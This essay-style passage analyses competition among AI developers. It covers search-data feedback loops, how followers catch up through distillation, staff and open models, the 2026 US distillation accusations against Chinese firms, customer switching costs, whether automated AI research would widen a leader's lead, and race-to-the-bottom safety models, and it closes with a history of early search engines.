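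The experiment can't show whether Google's data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level. Allcott and colleagues estimated how much Google's data would improve Bing, a much larger search engine than Cliqz. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how much more often people clicked on the top result as Bing gathered data. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same small amount. The error formula approaches this kind of curve as b gets close to zero. Allcott and colleagues calculated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of searches in which people click on the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

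Both findings can be true because Cliqz was much smaller than Bing. A search engine seems to need a large amount of data to answer rare queries acceptably, and beyond that more data help only slightly. A lack of data can therefore explain much of why Cliqz's results were worse, but not why Bing has only about a tenth of the US desktop market.

### Do better results win users?

A field experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that the loop is weakest at the step where better results are supposed to attract users. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. When they asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% of the Google users moved to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. A third of those who switched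 chose to keep Bing when the payment ended.

Many people seem to prefer Google partly because they have never tried anything else. Others don't get round to switching. Researchers offered to pay a group of people to use Bing for two days, and 46% of those who accepted were still using it two months later. Of those who stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

The researchers also secretly made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. These participants rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points.

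Allcott and colleagues combined these results to simulate what would happen if Google had to share its search data with Bing. Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. If users instead were attentive, could switch freely and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. The researchers call the data-sharing estimate speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to all queries. Some of them have worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google, so it is hard to say which company any bias would favor.

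I would put more weight on the experiment than on the simulation.

The experiment recorded people's behavior, and it shows that a company can fail to gain users even when its product is better than its reputation suggests.

### Raw text as a substitute for user feedback

Eric Lehman, a Google engineer, described a different threat to the loop in an internal email that became public through the US antitrust case against Google. He discussed BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by guessing missing words in ordinary text, which requires no clicks or ratings from users. In an excerpt that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Lehman drew the "startling conclusion" that user feedback could be "largely replaced by unsupervised learning from raw text". If so, a company with no search users, perhaps even a start-up, could build a system that beat Google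 on relevance.

Lehman had already seen something similar in translation, where machine learning had wiped out most past advantages. Google invested heavily and did well, but a small start-up still beat its new translator on benchmarks. Hagiu and Wright describe a change like this in speech recognition. Dictation programs such as Dragon used to improve the longer one person used them, which discouraged that person from switching. Developers then trained systems on large existing speech databases, and those systems could recognize a new user's speech with little or no practice. Many companies now sell such systems.

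Lehman was right that outsiders could learn from raw text. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all built leading models without a search engine's click data. But Google could learn from raw text too, and it remains a leading developer. Learning from raw text made user data less of a barrier to newcomers, while the cost of computing power grew in importance.

Google's share of the search market barely changed after Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, and was still about 90% worldwide in September 2024. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that a better algorithm can't make up for a lack of data. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that Google may instead have kept its share because most of its users never tried the new Bing. Google also benefited from deals that made it the default search engine, some of which a US court found unlawful in 2024. Market shares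 can't show whether a rival produced more relevant answers, which is what Lehman warned might happen.

### What chatbots and coding agents learn from use

If every developer can train on much the same public text, the data their own products generate may be what sets them apart. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data are generated and who gets them, and less from owning a large stock of old data.

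A chatbot can learn more from a conversation than a search engine can from a click, because the conversation shows the whole task and often includes the user's correction of a bad answer. Coding agents, which write and run programs, get even clearer feedback, because their code either passes its tests or fails. But a developer can produce much of that feedback without customers, by giving its model programming problems and checking the answers automatically. Customers add knowledge of which tasks matter and of unusual failures that nobody thought to test for. Those failures are the equivalent of rare search queries, where Klein and colleagues found that data helped most.

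The model's developer may not be the company that collects these data. Cursor, a coding tool, combines models from several developers, and a tool of this kind can record which suggestions programmers accept. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation in theory. A company that builds an application on a developer's AI model gradually learns how to adapt that model more cheaply. If this knowledge doesn't carry over to other models, the company becomes tied to the developer, which may charge a low fee at first to encourage this. If the knowledge does carry over, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. Xu and colleagues assume that the AI model's quality stays constant, so their theory concerns how a leader keeps customers, not whether usage makes its models more capable.

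Outsiders can't measure that second effect directly because usage records are private, but indirect evidence suggests that it has not been decisive so far. ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals in late 2024, yet OpenAI's best model won blind comparisons only narrowly. Followers can also use distillation to copy some of what a leader has learned. The effect might be stronger for coding agents, since they do longer and more varied work than the chatbots of 2024.

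Learning about individual customers probably gives a leader stronger protection. An assistant that remembers a company's projects, style and past mistakes is more useful to that company than an equally capable one without that knowledge. This makes existing customers harder to win over, but a rival with a better model can still compete for everyone else.

### Proprietary data in a neglected sector

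An entrant in a neglected sector may start level with the AI leaders, because even a huge stock of general data can contain nothing about the entrant's task. Hagiu and Wright quote Dennis Mortensen, founder of the scheduling start-up x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI), who said in 2015 that Google had no data on software negotiating meeting times with people, despite running Gmail and Google Calendar. But a general-purpose model can now write emails to arrange meetings without x.ai's records, so an advantage based on task-specific data can disappear when general models improve.

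The simple methods that make entry cheap also need little data, so a larger store of it does little to protect a leader. The regression for predicting wheat yields has only three weights to learn. If the formula fits and new farms resemble the old ones, 1,000 past harvests bring its average squared error to within about 0.3% of the lowest level that the formula can reach. With 10,000 harvests, the error would be within 0.03%, an improvement no farmer would notice. A pioneer's larger archive therefore gives it almost no advantage once a rival has signed up enough farms to collect 1,000 harvests.

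Data would protect the entrant better in a task with many rare but costly cases, such as diagnosing unusual diseases in cattle. One farm might see a disease once in ten years, while a company serving thousands of farms would see it every week. The company still needs permission to combine the farms' records. If each farm insists on keeping its data separate, the company can tailor its product to existing customers but has little extra to offer new ones. The company also needs records that a rival can't buy from a vet, a laboratory or an equipment maker. An entrant that pays to digitise a sector's paper files gets a lasting advantage only if it can keep others from using those records.

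## How followers catch up

A company that starts behind doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, download a model somebody else paid to train, or train its own model on answers from the leader's product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much these channels help a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai together.

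A channel for catching up narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new training method halves everyone's training costs, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

### Papers, staff and free models

Followers can often reconstruct a breakthrough from very little public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for o1.

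The follower still has to work out the details and then train a model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. Copying also doesn't save followers most of the cost of research, as the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show. Leaders can publish less, and they also read the followers' papers.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Korinek and Vipra note that its model briefly topped a widely used ranking in March 2024. So people who leave a leader can overtake it, at least if backers like Google and Amazon pay for their chips. Leaders respond with high pay, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Large companies also absorb rival teams, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired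 the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

An open-weight model saves a follower the cost of pre-training. A company that writes reports for dairy farms can download one and adapt it to veterinary records. But its rivals can download the same model, and the company can't control whether the next version will be free. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away its first Llama model in 2023 because it was a latecomer and the model was too weak to matter otherwise. If that is right, developers have less reason to give models away as they catch up. Meta and Alibaba have since moved towards closed releases, though Meta says it will eventually offer open versions of its newer models.

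Falling hardware prices help anyone who buys later. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, the compute used in leading models grew 4.1-fold a year over about 15 years while spending on it grew 3.1-fold, which implies that the price of a unit of compute fell by about a quarter each year. But leaders buy the new chips too, and usually get them first. In early 2026, chip rental prices rose, so waiting didn't save money.

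A follower's best hope of getting ahead is to develop better algorithms itself, since the other channels mostly pass on what the leader already has. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and it loses less than the leader when one fails, because the leader's training runs cost many times more. But testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes compute, and Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. The transformer also saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favours the companies that can afford them.

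### What distillation transfers

In distillation, engineers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this project and reports that the researchers warned against relying on the method too much.

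The table compares DeepSeek's R1 with three smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs, and shows how much of R1's performance carried over to them. Epoch AI collected the scores. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions with four possible answers.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
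| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student kept most of the teacher's mathematical ability, but on science it scored only a little above the 25% expected from random guessing. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore get it very cheaply. For broad capability, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, a large saving but less than the tenfold gap.

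Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reward its successes. The student model has to make its own attempts, and generating them uses most of the compute. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation therefore matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. Both have worked on models that use distillation, so they know the subject well but may have an interest in playing it down.

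A student model can even surpass its teacher if its developer keeps training it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier article by Lambert, says that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, and credits this largely to distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use Opus freely, whereas an outside follower has access only to what the leader sells.

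Leaders can make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, or by closing suspicious accounts. They could also keep their best models to themselves, but they would lose the revenue from selling access.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The agencies called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations, including that Moonshot had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025 and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (fragments of text)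 by mid-2026. The agencies described fake accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from. They also objected that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of the distilled data. They were cautious about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's commerce ministry replied that the charges were baseless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, also quote the ministry's threat to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The ministry had made a similar case in the summer, when US officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. It argued then that Chinese models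 follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that many US companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

At least one American developer has learned from a Chinese model. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of post-training its own model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios defends "legitimate" distillation and condemns covert, large-scale copying. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist says that US companies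 lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The most detailed public numbers came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges could amount to 150–400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he considers DeepSeek's use negligible. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models, so the true totals may be much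 larger.

The claim about Kimi K3 looks weaker. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Lambert thinks this left too little time for training on Fable 5's outputs to have mattered, though training on outputs from older Claude models could have.

Distillation probably helped some of these companies, especially MiniMax, but no published measurement supports the claim that it is the main reason for their progress. Better detection may make it possible to test this, because companies that lose access to American models should fall further behind if distillation is the core of their method.

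### How far behind the followers are

Catching up used to look easy. By September 2024, 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models that surpassed the original version. By then OpenAI had moved on too. On the ranking they used, its latest model scored 1,316 and the original GPT-4 scored 1,186. Their formula turns a difference of d points into a probability of winning a blind comparison:

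probability = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 130 points above another is expected to win 68% of their comparisons. A company that had only just matched the original GPT-4 would therefore have lost about two comparisons in three against OpenAI's current model.

The usual measure of a lag is now the time since a closed model first did as well as the best current open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute.

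| What the test measures | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (UK institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

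The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. The lag may also be longer than the general index suggests, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions.

These figures also roughly indicate how far China trails, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

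### The price of matching an older model

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If a model's final training run cost C and efficiency improves g-fold a year, a follower that matches the model t years later pays

C/gᵗ

provided chips cost the same. Estimates of g vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites figures of about 3 and 4, while doubting that efficiency improves at any steady exponential rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and arrives at 60. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong version, considers that much too high but thinks 3 is too low for a follower. The table takes 10 as a middle value and assumes that the original run cost $300 million.

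| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost 6 months later | Cost 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $173 million | $100 million |
| 10-fold | $95 million | $30 million |
| 60-fold | $39 million | $5 million |

Even by the lowest estimate, the cost falls by two-thirds in a year, but this covers only final runs. If final runs make up 12–23% of a follower's research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, a $30 million run implies spending $130–250 million on research compute in total. The table also excludes the price of using a finished model, which can fall for other reasons, such as more efficient ways of running it.

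### Why catching up is not overtaking

While the follower spends $30 million to match last year's model, the leader is training the next one. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. To account for better methods as well, researchers use a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

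Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, uses equally good methods and grows just as fast. It then reaches the leader's present level after

ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years

or about ten months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the lag falls to ln(3.3)/ln(15), or a little over five months. Capability doesn't depend on effective compute alone, so this is a rough calculation, but its results are close to the measured lags.

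On these assumptions, the follower matches every model the leader makes, but always five months late. To overtake, it would have to expand its compute faster than the leader, or find a better method and keep it secret long enough to use it. Epoch AI thinks a tenfold disadvantage is probably too large to overcome through efficiency, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

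### Making money from second place

Many customers don't need the best model. If the best models of five months ago were good enough to sort a dairy's invoices, the dairy will choose the cheapest model that matches them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, on a test of difficult science questions, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models led at the top of the range. Followers can now compete for more business than they could then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

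Lower fixed costs let a follower break even on much less revenue. Suppose a leader spends $2 billion a year on training and charges each customer $100, with running costs of $50 per customer. It needs $4 billion in annual sales to break even. A follower with the same running costs that spends $200 million a year on training and charges $60 needs only $1.2 billion, even though its margin is one sixth rather than one half.

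Releasing the weights makes this harder, because any cloud company can run the model and charge less than its developer does. Even if a follower makes a profit, the money helps it overtake the leader only if it lets the follower invest in compute faster than the leader does.

### How easily customers change suppliers

A follower that matches a leader's model gains little if customers don't switch. Developers who buy access to models through an API seem willing to. On OpenRouter, a service that sends each request to the model the developer picks, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, 2026, for the first time since February 2024. But OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, and large companies often buy through negotiated contracts instead.

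*69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey that asked 169 organisations with at least 100 employees which platforms they use to run AI agents. In total, 168 respondents mentioned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft 216 times, so some use more than one supplier, though most have a main one. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's platform, 52 named it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

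The respondents volunteered, and the leading platform changed between surveys as the sample changed, so the ranking of suppliers means little. The distinction between using a platform and building on it is more useful. A company that only sends text to a model can switch models by changing the connection and repeating its tests. An agent that reads files and operates other software also needs a layer of code that controls what it can access, the order of its steps and what happens when one fails. If the supplier provides that layer, a customer that leaves has to rebuild the connections and permissions and test them again.

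Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on agents and a rival supplier offers the same quality for 20% less, a saving of $200,000 a year. If switching costs $20,000, the company recovers that in five or six weeks. If it has to rebuild its agents for $500,000, recovering the cost takes two and a half years, and few buyers would count on today's price difference lasting that long.

Buyers appear to know about this risk. When VentureBeat asked what worried them most about letting a model supplier control their agents, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools and 16% chose lock-in. A third expected to combine a supplier's tools with outside ones by the end of 2026, while 26% expected to rely on a service that the supplier manages. Companies that combine tools will find it easier to switch to a cheaper follower, but also to leave that follower for the next one.

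## Whether automated AI research would widen a lead

A five-month gap between the leader and a follower is small as long as both improve at a steady rate. AI that does AI research could make the gap large, because a company with a slightly better model would do research slightly faster and use the results to build a still better model. Whether that happens depends on how the rate of progress changes as AI becomes more capable.

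Suppose that a company's capability, A, grows by a constant percentage:

dA/dt = gA

If capability grows exponentially at rate g and the follower stays a time L behind, the leader is always e^(gL) times as capable. With g = 0.5 per year and a lag of six months, this ratio is 1.28.

Now suppose that more capable AI also raises the growth rate:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b), where b > 0

With b = 1 and k = 0.5, a leader that starts at A = 1 reaches 2/(2 − t) after t years. The table compares two companies six months apart under each law. The leader's initial growth rate is the same under both laws.

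| Years from now | Steady growth: leader / follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader / follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 / 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 / 1.65 | 1.28 | 4.00 / 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 2.40 / 1.87 | 1.28 | 8.00 / 2.67 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 2.59 / 2.01 | 1.28 | 20.00 / 3.33 | 6 |

The formula for accelerating growth gives infinite capability after two years, so it must stop applying before then. The follower stays six months behind, but the leader achieves far more in each successive six months. If b is negative, growth slows as AI improves, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks towards 1.

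### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI has to speed up research enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, but developers also hired many more researchers and bought many more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They roughly estimate that research effort and training efficiency have both tripled each year, so effort has to triple every time efficiency does to keep progress steady.

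A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's general capability index. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, 7 points would roughly triple research effort, and progress would sustain itself. The economists estimate that the effect since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point, so 7 points would slightly less than double research effort. On that estimate b is negative, though the effect seems to be growing. Two of the nine authors say in a note for the evaluation group METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

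Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, make a stronger case for acceleration. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that once AI automates AI research, better software could speed up progress even without additional chips. They read the historical evidence as showing that research effort improves algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating despite diminishing returns.

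The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose AI does ten times as much thinking for a company whose chips stay the same. If thinking and experiments are equally important and can partly replace each other, research might go about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, and the company is already using all its chips, research won't go any faster.

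Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of compute and that training a model from scratch takes months, but they think both problems can be overcome. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training, so researchers can test more ideas on the same chips. This helps less if researchers have to run ever larger experiments to find out what improves the largest models.

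Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how well thinking can replace computing power. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which described their findings as inconclusive in its own paper. How well one can replace the other is central to the debate and is still unknown.

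AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls to 50.5% of the original, less than a twofold gain, and further progress on that step could save at most another 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary spurts of growth are likely. They also warn that AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case a leader in automated research might not gain a comparable lead in what it can sell.

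### How the speed of copying matters

Even a temporary speed-up can widen a lead if followers take as long as before to copy each advance. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a five-month lag leaves followers with about a third of the leader's effective compute. If progress becomes twice as fast and copying still takes five months, this threefold gap is squared, to nearly tenfold. But if followers also use AI to work twice as fast, the lag falls to two and a half months and the gap stays threefold. Followers may get this speed-up from the leader itself, because their engineers can use the coding agents it sells.

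### How much AI research AI does in 2026

AI now writes much of the leading developers' code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes involved little human interaction. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

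Research output doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code written. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good as the old, Anthropic's figure implies that its researchers get more than twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

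If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, while training compute grows at its old pace, the algorithms must be improving perhaps 2–3 times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4–9 times.
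3. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. But this is weak support, because people judge their own productivity badly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

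METR's estimate counts against the strongest version of the compute objection. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so progress can apparently speed up without it. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and the estimate doesn't show how much extra computing power Anthropic put into experiments.

AI still does badly when it has to invent a new method alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The study covers only one technique, but it is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which describes AI agents writing code and running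 experiments while people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company can speed up its research a lot by using AI this way, but its human researchers may still be a bottleneck.

### Whether the gaps have widened

Public evidence doesn't show one company widening its lead. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models and a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from all developers. The difference might mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other leading developers also use AI heavily in their research, so Anthropic would gain on them only if its AI helped more.

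The measured lags of open-weight models show no clear trend either. But the gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, a four-month lag is as large a gap as an eight-month lag was at the old pace. These figures also exclude leads in unreleased models.

### Why close rivals take more risks

Faster research leaves developers less time to find and fix dangerous flaws before the next model arrives. A company can slow down to test its models if it has a large lead, but it may be overtaken if a rival is close behind.

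Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this mathematically. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

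Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. The rival can win by cutting its safety level to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader keeps its own safety level down to

s = Δ/e

or to 1 if its lead is larger than e. If e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, but with a lead of 0.6 it accepts only 40%.

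More competitors usually make things worse. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so the leader tends to have a closer rival. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

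However, extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values of μ and e, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow development. Real companies release many AI models and can learn from small accidents. The model leaves out regulators, who can't stop an unsafe project they don't know about, so its finding that knowledge of rivals raises the risk is not a good argument for secrecy.

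### Racing or concentrated power

In the race model, automated research that widened the leader's advantage would make the world safer, because the leader could take more precautions. But in the model, every outcome without an accident counts as a success, even if one company ends up controlling the technology. Korinek and Vipra warn that, with much more powerful AI, market concentration could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power". No competitor could restrain a company that was far ahead if it misused its position, or if it was careless despite having time for precautions.

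Fear of such power also makes racing more dangerous. If companies expect the winner to dominate permanently, losing is worse for them, and e rises. With a lead of 0.3, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. The risk may therefore be highest early in an acceleration, when rivals are still close but already expect the winner to leave the rest behind.

Merging the teams would reduce racing but concentrate power. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which would lower the enmity between teams (e) without requiring a single winner. I expect agreements that limit what the winner can do would help with both dangers, though they would be hard to enforce against a company with a very large lead.

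Racing looks like the more immediate danger in late 2026 because several developers are close together and at least one appears to be speeding up. Concentrated power would become the greater worry if AI research began to accelerate on its own and the leader kept its methods secret.

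## How search engines displaced one another

Google is the usual example of a newcomer that beat richer companies with a clever formula. Web search was already crowded when Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two Stanford students, founded the company in September 1998, and within about five years it had passed all the leaders. Its rise may be the best evidence that simple methods and neglected markets let entrants overtake leaders, depending on how much of its success came from the formula and whether established companies had neglected search.

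### What the early leaders did well

Yahoo began in 1994 as a list of websites kept by two Stanford students. Its staff sorted sites into a directory by hand, which gave reliable results while the web was small. Lycos, which began at Carnegie Mellon University the same year, collected pages automatically and had catalogued about 60 million documents by late 1996. Excite tried to match the idea behind a query as well as its exact words. Researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation launched AltaVista in December 1995, partly to show off the company's machines. It indexed every word of about 16 million pages and answered queries very quickly.

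All of these search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. A travel agent could push its page up the results by repeating "cheap flights" a hundred times in white text on a white background. Brin and Page reported in their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that only one of the top four commercial search engines listed its own site among the first ten results for its own name.

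The leaders had little reason to fix this because they had become portals, sites that offered news, email, shopping and chat and earned money from banner advertising. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, a visitor who reads ten pages of news earns the site ten cents, while one who finds the right link immediately and leaves earns it one cent.

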